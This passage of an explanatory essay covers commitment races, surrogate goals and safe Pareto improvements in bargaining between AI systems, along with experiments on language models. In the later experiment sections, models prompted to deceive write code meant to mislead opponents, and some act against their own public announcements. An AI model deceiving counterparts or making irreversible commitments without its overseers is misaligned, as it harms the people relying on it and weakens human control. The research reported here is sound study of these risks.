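The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a threatener may have private information about how much he would lose by carrying out each threat. If Bob would actually lose 12 by smashing the statue, he would expect 25.8 from threatening it and would choose to threaten the warehouse instead. Alice could draw him back to the statue by giving in to threats against it 91% of the time, but if he would lose only 9, she would be giving in more often than necessary.

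### Renegotiating after a clash

Two parties can also agree on what to do if their demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. The first demands a 50% share for its own values. The second demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if the first refuses. Each could add a clause to its program that applies only if the other program has one too. Under this clause, if their demands clash, both try to take over without using doomsday devices. They would still make the same demands and end up in conflict, but the conflict would be less destructive.

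*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies this kind of renegotiation between programs that can read each other. A renegotiating program first checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If so, it works out the outcome of both following their original programs. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it. Otherwise, the program acts as it would have without renegotiation.

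Even if renegotiation would improve on every outcome, a party might not take part for fear that its willingness to renegotiate will make the other bargain harder. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that each party is certain the other won't punish renegotiation. That is, when the two programs don't end up renegotiating, the other program treats a renegotiating program exactly as it would have treated the original one.

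Under this assumption, Alice can't lose by adding a renegotiation clause. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate or proposes a different improvement, she gets what she would have got without the clause. If it proposes the same improvement, she does at least as well. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that a party renegotiates when it would otherwise be indifferent, so Alice and Bob both add the clause, even if their beliefs about each other's demands are badly wrong.

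### A floor under the worst outcomes

The parties still need to propose the same improvement, and choosing it could become another bargaining problem. To make agreement more likely, DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program specify a set of improvements it would accept. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Each program's set can also depend on how the other program chooses its own, so a party can offer a modest improvement only to an opponent who would accept nothing better.

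With these programs, the parties can guarantee themselves a minimum payoff, which DiGiovanni and colleagues call the Pareto meet minimum. A party's minimum is the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In one of their examples, two assistants schedule a meeting for their employers. The first slot is worth 3 to one employer and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both employers get 0. Only the first two slots are efficient, so each employer's minimum is 1. Even if each assistant starts by insisting on its employer's favourite slot, renegotiation guarantees each employer at least 1, the value of the third slot.

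The proof also requires Alice to be certain that if she adds particular outcomes to the set she would accept, Bob won't punish her by removing outcomes she likes. The outcomes she adds never give Bob more than he would have got anyway, except to bring him up to his minimum. He could already get that minimum by accepting her favourite efficient outcome, so he has no obvious reason to hold out for it. If she added outcomes better for him, he might refuse everything else.

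In Chicken, a player's worst efficient outcome is to yield while the other dares, so each player's floor is −1. Two players who both dare would each get at least −1 instead of −10. In the division game, the split of 100 to 0 is efficient, so the floor is 0, which players already get when they clash. In the dispute over 100 units, fighting was worth 40 and 20 to the two parties, so it doesn't fall below the floor either. The guarantee therefore protects parties only from conflicts that are worse for them than giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that some parties will have no reason to agree to anything better than the floor.

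DiGiovanni has since listed problems with the argument. The published program offers its fallback to any opponent willing to renegotiate in this way, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. It seems possible to fix this by withholding the fallback from opponents who do, but he hasn't yet confirmed that this works.

Another problem comes from Soto's point that letting an action depend on more information can make an agent exploitable. An agent worried about this may ignore the details of its opponent's program and check only whether the opponent uses safe Pareto improvements. If it then demands more from opponents that do, it punishes renegotiation, which the proof assumes agents don't do. The proof also assumes that the parties submit their programs simultaneously, so it doesn't cover a party that commits first to influence the other.

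### How a cheaper clash encourages higher demands

When the parties know in advance that a clash will do them less harm, they may demand more. Economists call this kind of effect moral hazard, as when insured people take more risks.

Suppose Alice thinks Bob will demand 40 units with probability 0.8 and 50 with probability 0.2. If she demands 50, she gets 50 for certain. If she demands 60, she gets 60 only when he demands 40.

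| Payoff from a clash | Value of demanding 50 | Value of demanding 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 48 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 52 |

She demands half when a clash gives her nothing, but 60 when it gives her 20. If Bob has the same beliefs about her, he does the same, so they clash and get 20 each, whereas without the agreement they would have got 50 each. The agreement still improves the outcome for any fixed pair of demands, but here it changes their demands and so makes both worse off. With these beliefs, 60 is the better demand whenever a clash gives more than 10.

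The same thing can happen in Chicken, even if the fallback that replaces a crash pays only the floor of −1. When Bob dares, Alice now gets −1 whether she dares or yields, and when he yields, she does better by daring. Neither player has a reason to yield, so both dare and get −1. In the earlier example, where players dared one time in nineteen and had accurate beliefs about each other, each expected about −0.53 without the fallback. The fallback therefore greatly helps players who were certain to crash, but hurts players who mostly yielded because they feared one.

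### Improving every outcome in proportion

Moral hazard arises here because the agreement improves only the outcome of a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, describe a way to improve the outcomes without changing what the parties have reason to do. In their example, two countries dispute part of a seaway that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed part by sending its navy or making a diplomatic announcement. If both send navies, they fight a war that harms both.

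Each country could also claim the whole seaway, but a country choosing alone always does better by claiming only the disputed part. If they coordinate, however, both can claim the whole seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement. The first then gets 8 and the second gets −1, a larger total than either country could expect from the usual outcomes.

The countries use this larger total to play what Sauerberg and Oesterheld call a token game. Each writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers at the same time. They have already promised to carry out a particular lottery over real actions for each possible pair of words. The lotteries turn a payoff of v in the original dispute into 0.6v + 2.

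| Choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| One navy, one announcement | 5 and 0 | 5 and 2 |
| Two announcements | 2 and 2 | 3.2 and 3.2 |
| Two navies | −10 and −10 | −4 and −4 |

(The published table gives −5.5 for two navies, but the formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even lottery between a war and two announcements.)

No outcome is worse for either country than before, and their incentives are the same. In both games, "navy" is the better choice if the probability that the other country chooses it is below 3/13, or about 23%. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that players will play two games the same way if one game's payoffs are a rescaled version of the other's. If so, making war less damaging doesn't make the countries more aggressive.

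Observers can also check afterwards whether the countries kept their promises, so courts or concern for reputation could enforce them. By contrast, a threatener can trust a surrogate goal only if it can tell how the other party makes decisions, which is hard when those decisions happen in someone's mind.

This method doesn't work in ordinary Chicken. When one player gets 0 and the other gets −1, neither can do better without the other doing worse, so a safe improvement has to leave both payoffs unchanged. The only rule of the form av + b that keeps 0 at 0 and −1 at −1 leaves every other payoff unchanged too, so the payoff from a crash stays at −10.

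If the players could prove what they would have done by default, they could agree to replace a crash with something better. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that such a safe improvement exists whenever the default game includes an inefficient outcome. One of their examples is a player known to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper. But most players can adjust their supposed defaults once they know about the replacement, which brings back moral hazard.

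In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld get around this by selling the savings to an outsider. They use a version of Chicken in which a crash gives each player −9 and every other outcome gives them 6 in total. The players agree never to crash in reality. If their token choices would produce a crash, they choose a real outcome worth 6 and give an outside bettor 24, so they still end up with −9 each. The bettor pays them a fixed price in advance for this bet. If the bettor expects each player to dare one time in six, the bet is worth 24/36, or about 0.67. At that price, each player gains about 0.33 in every outcome, so their incentives stay the same.

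The players must not make any other commitments before the sale. Otherwise, they could raise the price by binding themselves to strategies that make a crash more likely. The method also works only if the bettor can't influence the game and the players value the payments in the same way as the game's other outcomes.

### Two conditions on demands

When the parties can't keep their incentives the same, they need some other assurance that making a clash less harmful won't lead to higher demands. DiGiovanni proposes two conditions. Under participation independence, an agent demands what it would have demanded if the other party hadn't taken part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known before choosing that the other party wouldn't take part.

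Alice can satisfy participation independence but violate foreknowledge independence. Suppose she expects Bob to accept the 20-unit fallback, so she commits to demanding 60 whether or not he accepts it. This satisfies the first condition because her demand doesn't depend on his participation. But it violates the second, because she would have demanded 50 if she had known in advance that he would refuse the fallback.

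Participation independence gives Bob a reason to accept the fallback, since refusing it won't lower Alice's demand. In the setting of simultaneous programs, participation independence and the assumptions about punishment are together enough to make each party willing to take part. But both parties can still raise their demands because they expect a fallback, which is how they ended up with 20 each instead of 50.

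Foreknowledge independence prevents this, because Alice and Bob would each demand 50, as they would without a fallback. It also limits the damage if one party doesn't take part. Without it, Alice might demand 60, mistakenly believing that Bob has accepted the fallback, and if he demands 50, both get nothing. DiGiovanni regards this protection as an advantage of the condition but isn't sure the condition is necessary. His definitions of both conditions are provisional.

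To verify either condition, Bob has to know what Alice would have done in a situation that didn't occur. Clippy had the same problem when it wanted to know what Friendly would have demanded without a procedure for avoiding conflict. Bob may be able to work this out from a program if he can read all of it, but he won't learn how its designers chose the demand. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals might make verification easier. If Alice gave an AI system a surrogate goal and let it make all her bargaining decisions, others might only need to check that she had changed its goals.

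### Why the order of commitments matters

For a surrogate goal to work this way, Alice may have to adopt it before she decides how firmly to bargain. Suppose she expects Bob to threaten the statue but doesn't care about it yet. If she chooses her policy now, she will refuse every demand, because she wouldn't mind losing the statue. Bob will then threaten the warehouse instead. But if she first comes to care about the statue as much as the warehouse, she has the same reasons to give in as before, and Bob can safely threaten the statue.

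DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitment. If so, an agent that follows the usual advice to delay commitments until it knows more may wait too long and lose the option. The same could be true of other safe Pareto improvements if giving both parties a reason to take part is harder after one of them has committed.

Early commitments of other kinds can also rule out safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni calls this lock-out. For example, developers worried about an AI system's values might forbid the system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could have prevented this by making an exception for surrogate goals when the system can't consult humans.

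Going updateless might have a similar effect, since DiGiovanni counts resolving to follow updateless decision theory as a commitment. An agent that resolves to do this before hearing of surrogate goals will adopt one later only if its policy allows it. An open-minded agent could add surrogate goals to its prior when it learns of them, but by then it may already have committed to resisting threats.

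Even if an improvement beats the default, an agent may have a third option that is better still. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the justification for surrogate goals. For example, protecting the statue is better for Alice than leaving Bob to threaten the warehouse, but she would prefer that he threaten the statue and she always refuse. One possible answer is for Alice to first decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal, then make her other commitments. But she has to be able to keep the two decisions separate, and Bob has to believe that she has done so.

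### A race to adopt the safer device

Critics have argued that surrogate goals can create a race of their own. If Alice chooses her policy first, she can commit to refusing all demands, whichever target Bob threatens. He then has no reason to choose the warehouse, because the statue costs him less to attack. If Bob chooses first, he can commit to threatening only the warehouse, which gives Alice a reason to keep giving in. But both may believe they come first in logical time. Alice then commits to refusing and expects Bob to switch to the statue, while Bob commits to threatening the warehouse and expects her to give in. He burns down the warehouse, which is the outcome the surrogate goal was meant to prevent.

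Defenders reply that Alice should work out how she would respond if Bob could threaten only the warehouse, and then commit to responding the same way to threats against the statue. Bob should ignore any weaker promise. This would solve the problem, but it is hard to see how a person or a company could make such a commitment. Once surrogate goals are common, there may be no way to tell how firmly Alice would have bargained if they did not exist.

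Competition makes this harder. Suppose many people send AI systems to bargain for them, and threateners can't tell how firmly each system would have bargained without a surrogate goal. A system that always refuses loses nothing when the target is a statue and 100 when it is a warehouse. One that gives in 90% of the time loses an average of 27 when the target is a statue and 37 when it is a warehouse. Always refusing therefore loses less as long as fewer than 30% of threats are against warehouses. Once enough threateners have switched to statues, owners who make their systems firmer will do better than the rest, until threateners have a reason to switch back. A system with a reputation for keeping its promise could avoid this if threateners can recognise it.

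### Choosing among improvements

A party can usually choose among many safe Pareto improvements, and different parties may prefer different ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. In the dispute where fighting is worth 40 and 20, the first party might insist on a fallback of 75 and 25, and the second on 45 and 55, the same splits they originally couldn't agree on. If their programs renegotiate only when both propose the same fallback, the parties still fight.

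Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied this problem by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Letting the players pay each other made safe improvements available in many more token games and increased the average gain. But payments also tended to make it harder to agree on which improvement to use, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

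The parties can agree more easily on a wasteful fallback because it leaves them less to fight over. In the first example, the fallback gave each party 20 units and left 60 of the 100 unclaimed. A fallback of 50 each would waste nothing, and raising demands would do no harm, since two parties who both demanded 60 would still get 50 each. But a party that expects to get 60 has a reason to refuse that fallback, and parties who could agree on it would already have settled how to divide the units.

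## Whether advanced AI systems would solve the problem themselves

The remedies described so far require the parties to do difficult things, such as foreseeing a clash, checking each other's programs or agreeing on a fallback. More capable AI systems should be better at all of these, so perhaps people can leave the problem to them. When the Center on Long-Term Risk published its agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026, one reader asked why powerful AI systems wouldn't work this out for themselves, and added that too few people work on the basic problems of AI alignment to explore every narrow topic like this one.

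### The case for leaving it to them

When Alice and Bob crashed, each thought the other had only a 5% chance of committing, although anyone who reasoned as they did would certainly commit. A more capable agent should notice this mistake before it commits. According to Soto, Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences will very likely avoid commitment races and reach efficient outcomes.

AI systems may also be able to prove things to each other that people can't prove to one another. A system could show its code, or let a simpler program bargain for it, with instructions the other side can inspect. Capable systems might agree on a general procedure for resolving conflicts of interest before they discuss any particular conflict. The Center on Long-Term Risk partly agrees. It expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to stop working on them.

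AI systems that can check each other's code may still make incompatible commitments if the check takes too long. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either finishes checking. As before, promising to withdraw an incompatible demand would invite the other side to ask for more.

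*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because it strengthens threats as well as promises. It can help parties cooperate when they have little trust in each other, but it can also enable extortion and prevent parties from backing out when the stakes are high.

### Whether the difficulty grows with ability

Soto accepts that superintelligences will probably solve many problems that look impossible to us, but he distinguishes problems of fixed difficulty from problems that become harder as the parties become more capable. For example, as a machine gets better at the board game Go, beating a human becomes easier because the human doesn't improve with it, but beating a copy of itself stays hard.

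He thinks bargaining resembles playing against a copy of oneself. As all parties become more capable, they find more reliable ways to coordinate, but also cleverer ways to get a larger share for themselves. For instance, Alice may get better at recognising ordinary opponents who pretend to be stubborn, but they may also get better at pretending. Their chance of fooling her depends on their skill relative to hers, so it needn't fall when both improve.

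Coordination might still improve faster than trickery. Soto says this would make agreement easy between agents of similar ability, but calls it a further assumption. One reason to believe it is that some checks don't get harder as the parties become more capable. For example, a short program is equally easy to read whether a person or a superintelligence wrote it. The parties can therefore use simple programs to avoid some kinds of deception, but they still have to choose which programs to submit, and that choice can become a game of Chicken.

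Soto considers several ways superintelligences might converge. For example, they might all become updateless to the same degree, or bargain efficiently from the start without falling into commitment races. He puts the probability of such convergence below 50%, though this isn't a forecast that most bargains will fail. In the discussion under his post, he says that one of the likelier possibilities is a "logical handshake", in which each agent carries out its part of a joint plan once it is confident enough that the others will do the same.

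To become confident, however, each agent has to think about what the others will do, and an agent in a commitment race may be afraid to do that. If all the agents start out believing that such thinking is safe, they can explore the plan together and eventually adopt it. Soto grants that practical solutions suited to the real world might almost eliminate the problem, but he isn't sure he is that optimistic.

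### Which agents would survive

Even if no agent works out the best way to commit, competition might eliminate those that commit badly. Soto compares early, aggressive commitment with betting everything on one's prior. The usual alternative in gambling is the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run.

Suppose a gambler can bet at even odds on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Staking everything on heads at each toss gives the highest average wealth. After ten tosses, the average is about 6.2 times the starting amount, but the gambler has lost everything in more than 99% of cases. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler stakes 20% of current wealth each time and finishes about 22% ahead after six wins and four losses.

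An agent that commits to aggression gains a lot when others give way but loses heavily when they don't. An agent that adapts to its opponents avoids conflict, so it may survive longer, but opponents who exploit its flexibility may take most of its resources. Soto doesn't know which effect is stronger, and thinks the answer could differ between the training of a single AI system, competition on Earth and encounters between civilisations in different galaxies.

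The earlier game between firm and adaptive programs shows both effects. A firm program always asks for 90 of 100 units, and an adaptive one asks for 50 but accepts the remaining 10 from a firm one. Suppose agents with these programs meet at random, can't tell each other apart, and become more common if they earn more. If two firm agents get nothing when they meet, the population settles at 80% firm, and everyone earns 18 units on average. If they each lose 100 units instead, firm agents fall to about 27% of the population, and the average rises to about 39. Making conflict more destructive favours adaptive agents in this game, but it doesn't eliminate firm ones.

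Soto also suggests that how a superintelligence makes decisions may depend largely on accidents of its history. Training might reward simple planning habits, which could later develop into different decision theories in different systems. If so, developers may unintentionally influence how these systems bargain.

### An easy solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues for optimism. It claims that agents can think as long as they like before looking at each other's commitments, and it proposes a way to commit that limits the damage from small disagreements.

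Suppose two sides share a pie, and each commits to taking 51% and leaving the other 49%. Each side destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each loss causes a smaller loss in return, and both sides end up with 47%.

Without the further penalty, a side could demand 70% at no risk. It would get 70% if the other side asked for only 30%, and otherwise it would keep 49%, the most it could have had. With the penalty, a side that demands 70% against an opponent demanding 51% gets only 28%, and the opponent gets 9%.

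The rule works well only if the demands are nearly compatible. When both sides demand d% of the pie, each ends up with (200 − 3d)%. If both demand 55%, each keeps 35%, and if both demand 60%, each keeps 20%. If both demand two thirds, the whole pie is destroyed. According to the post, superintelligences will understand their own and each other's biases well enough to avoid large mismatches.

On 13 April 2025, after realising that agents might accidentally imagine each other too accurately, the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%. Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw: agents seem to gain by making the exception described earlier for stubborn opponents, which again rewards hasty commitments. The author withdrew the claim that agents can easily resist each other's influence by not looking. The remaining claim, which is more modest, is that the pie rule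 can stop a small overlap between demands from becoming a disaster.

A reader defended the optimistic conclusion with an argument like Samin's about boulders, saying that agents can deter bargainers from turning themselves into "rocks" by refusing their demands. If most rocks were bargainers in disguise, others would learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, so the disguise would stop working. The author thought this might better explain why commitment races could end fairly, but was less certain than before that they do. The defence also requires the refusals to influence agents who chose to become rocks before they understood any of this. The author tentatively suggested that even a very complex mind may decide using simple procedures, which a simpler mind could imagine in advance.

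### Decisions made before anyone understands them

DiGiovanni thinks people can safely leave some of these questions to AI systems, but fewer than optimists suppose. One reason is that an early system could be very good at science or planning and still be poor at this kind of bargaining. Skill at achieving one's own goals, or at reaching an outcome everyone wants, doesn't guarantee skill at commitment races. An early system may also have had little occasion to think about such races.

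Human developers could make the mistake first and build it into their systems. DiGiovanni gives the example of training a system to follow the Fair Policy with no other protection against conflict. If the system later met an opponent with a different idea of fairness, its greater intelligence might not help, because its developers would already have fixed its policy. Developers who understood the risk could at least avoid the worst commitments, even if they couldn't identify the best one.

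Even a system that sincerely tries to do what its developers want might take a risk they would reject, because it follows a different decision theory. DiGiovanni doubts that all AI systems will converge on one correct theory, especially in time for the most important decisions. He suggests at least telling systems to be cautious about hard decision-theoretic problems that they may have to settle without consulting people. The people they do consult would also need to understand these problems.

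He also thinks some cooperative commitments may take a long time to make credible, so waiting for better AI could mean starting too late. And developers who fail to give a system the goals they intended might still influence its prior or its attitude to conflict enough to make dangerous commitments less attractive. He is less sure how much these last two reasons matter.

These reasons mostly support keeping options open, for example by not giving early systems permanent policies. That doesn't require anyone to solve bargaining for superintelligences now. Even people who would leave everything to later systems have reason to keep options open, since a later system can only solve the problem if no earlier decision has already bound it.

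### Experiments with visible code and binding agreements

Several recent experiments test language models in situations related to commitment races. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had models read and write programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They first gave the models 239 programs written by people and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

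This is a useful step toward verification, but the question was fairly easy. A bargainer needs to know how a program would respond to many different opponents, including ones that try to exploit it. The models also did worse on programs that make random choices, and Yudkowsky's policy of sometimes refusing unfair offers is such a program.

In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for repeated play. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs after every ten moves. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive when it helped. Agents told to avoid deception mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics. Those told to deceive tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code meant to mislead. So visible code didn't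 stop agents from attempting deception, though the deceivers didn't do much better than their opponents.

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where individual incentives work against the common good. The models consistently defected when they played once with no mechanism to sustain cooperation. The researchers then added such mechanisms, including contracts and a mediator. Under a contract, players agree in advance to payments that depend on what they do. For example, suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets nothing. If a lone defector must pay the cooperator 2, each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

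A mediator acts for any player who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows beforehand. Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation, which is good evidence that current models can use binding arrangements when someone supplies them. However, these games mainly test whether players can reach an outcome that benefits them all. In Chicken or the division game, players would also have to agree on whose preferred outcome the contract should enforce.

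Both experiments also bear on Soto's question about selection. Tewolde and colleagues simulated populations in which models that earned more became more common, and found that this selection increased cooperation when the arrangements were in place. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents, but in their game about collecting coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both. Competition can therefore favour different kinds of agent depending on the rules.

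### How models bargain without binding commitments

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, including Chicken and a version of the division game. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the total. Two demands of 51% would slightly exceed the total, while two of 32% would leave 36% unclaimed. Most models took few risks in the group of games that included Chicken.

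These models were far more cautious than the reckless agents of a commitment race. But they had no way to bind themselves, and a committed opponent could exploit their caution. The results for demands also come from 16 mostly cheaper models, because Affonso tested the nine most capable ones only against fixed strategies.

Without binding commitments, parties may not agree on what an announcement means. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three leading models state a private plan, make a public announcement and then act, over ten rounds of six games. When a model acted against its announcement, it had usually stated that plan privately beforehand. The same model could always follow its announcements in one game and almost never in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others treated them as cheap talk, and the resulting payoff differences lasted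 from the first round to the last.

Suppose two such models bargained and one sincerely announced a final demand. If the other took the announcement for cheap talk, it might hold out and cause a clash. Capable systems would need a shared way to tell real commitments from mere statements, and the models in this experiment didn't develop one over ten rounds. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes prompts that could help researchers study this. In some, the other party only states its intentions, and in others, a contract with heavy penalties binds it.

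Models can discuss the strategy of commitment. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Anthropic's Claude reasoned explicitly about commitment in 85% of its games, Google's Gemini in 71% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in 62%. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time, but GPT-5.2 became credible for its passivity rather than its threats. A model can therefore discuss Schelling's ideas well and still acquire a reputation that weakens its position.

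### Tests of safer devices

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give models a surrogate goal, which redirects threats toward something harmless. In each of 101 scenarios, someone threatens either to spend money harming the model's user or to burn the same amount of their own money. A model with this goal should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

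Simply explaining the idea to the model worked poorly. Training it further on examples of the desired responses worked much better, as did dividing the task into three separate conversations. In the first, a model determines whether the threat is against the surrogate goal. If it is, a model translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat in the second conversation and chooses a response in the third, which doesn't mention surrogate goals. Keeping the conversations separate prevents the model from refusing just because the threat is harmless.

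The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. It changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1% to 5% when money might burn but nobody was making a threat, compared with about 9% for the models with extra training. The results are encouraging, but they come from models that were already old in 2026, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so the researchers had to adjust the instructions. The experiment didn't test whether a threatener would trust the surrogate goal enough to redirect its threat.

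The Center on Long-Term Risk wants to know whether models will preserve the option of using such devices. Its April 2026 agenda describes tests for failures such as endorsing an irreversible commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements, or not looking for alternatives before a major decision when there is time. The tests also cover whether models misunderstand the devices or are too confident about questions that experts haven't settled. The Center plans to start with simple conversations and move on to negotiations in which models delegate to other agents.

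The agenda reports an informal impression that current models were "mostly poor" at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though they helped with some conceptual tasks. This impression still needs systematic measurement. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) mentions a brief report on its first tests of whether models would unwisely rule out safe Pareto improvements. The Center was still building a benchmark for how well models reason about them, and a staff shortage was slowing the work. DiGiovanni's *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (2026) describes a procedure for further tests and gives a rough account of which failures are clearly bad.

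### From current models to stronger ones

The caution or confusion of current models may not carry over to their successors. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive generations, while cooperation among Google's models rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The Center on Long-Term Risk says it is unclear how well its tests will transfer to future systems, and it expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes cases.

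The experiments are more informative about DiGiovanni's worry than about Soto's. DiGiovanni worries that early systems might bind their successors, and today's models may resemble those systems fairly closely. If models endorse permanent commitments without considering the alternatives, developers have a reason not to let them make such commitments, even if a superintelligence would avoid this mistake.

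Soto's argument concerns what happens when all the parties improve together, and a stronger model's success against a fixed program or a weaker model is little evidence of that. In a better test, models from each generation would bargain with equally capable opponents, choose how long to think before committing, and be unable to withdraw their commitments. If clashes became rarer with each generation, even when the parties disagreed about what was fair, that would be evidence that coordination improves faster than the ability to exploit it.
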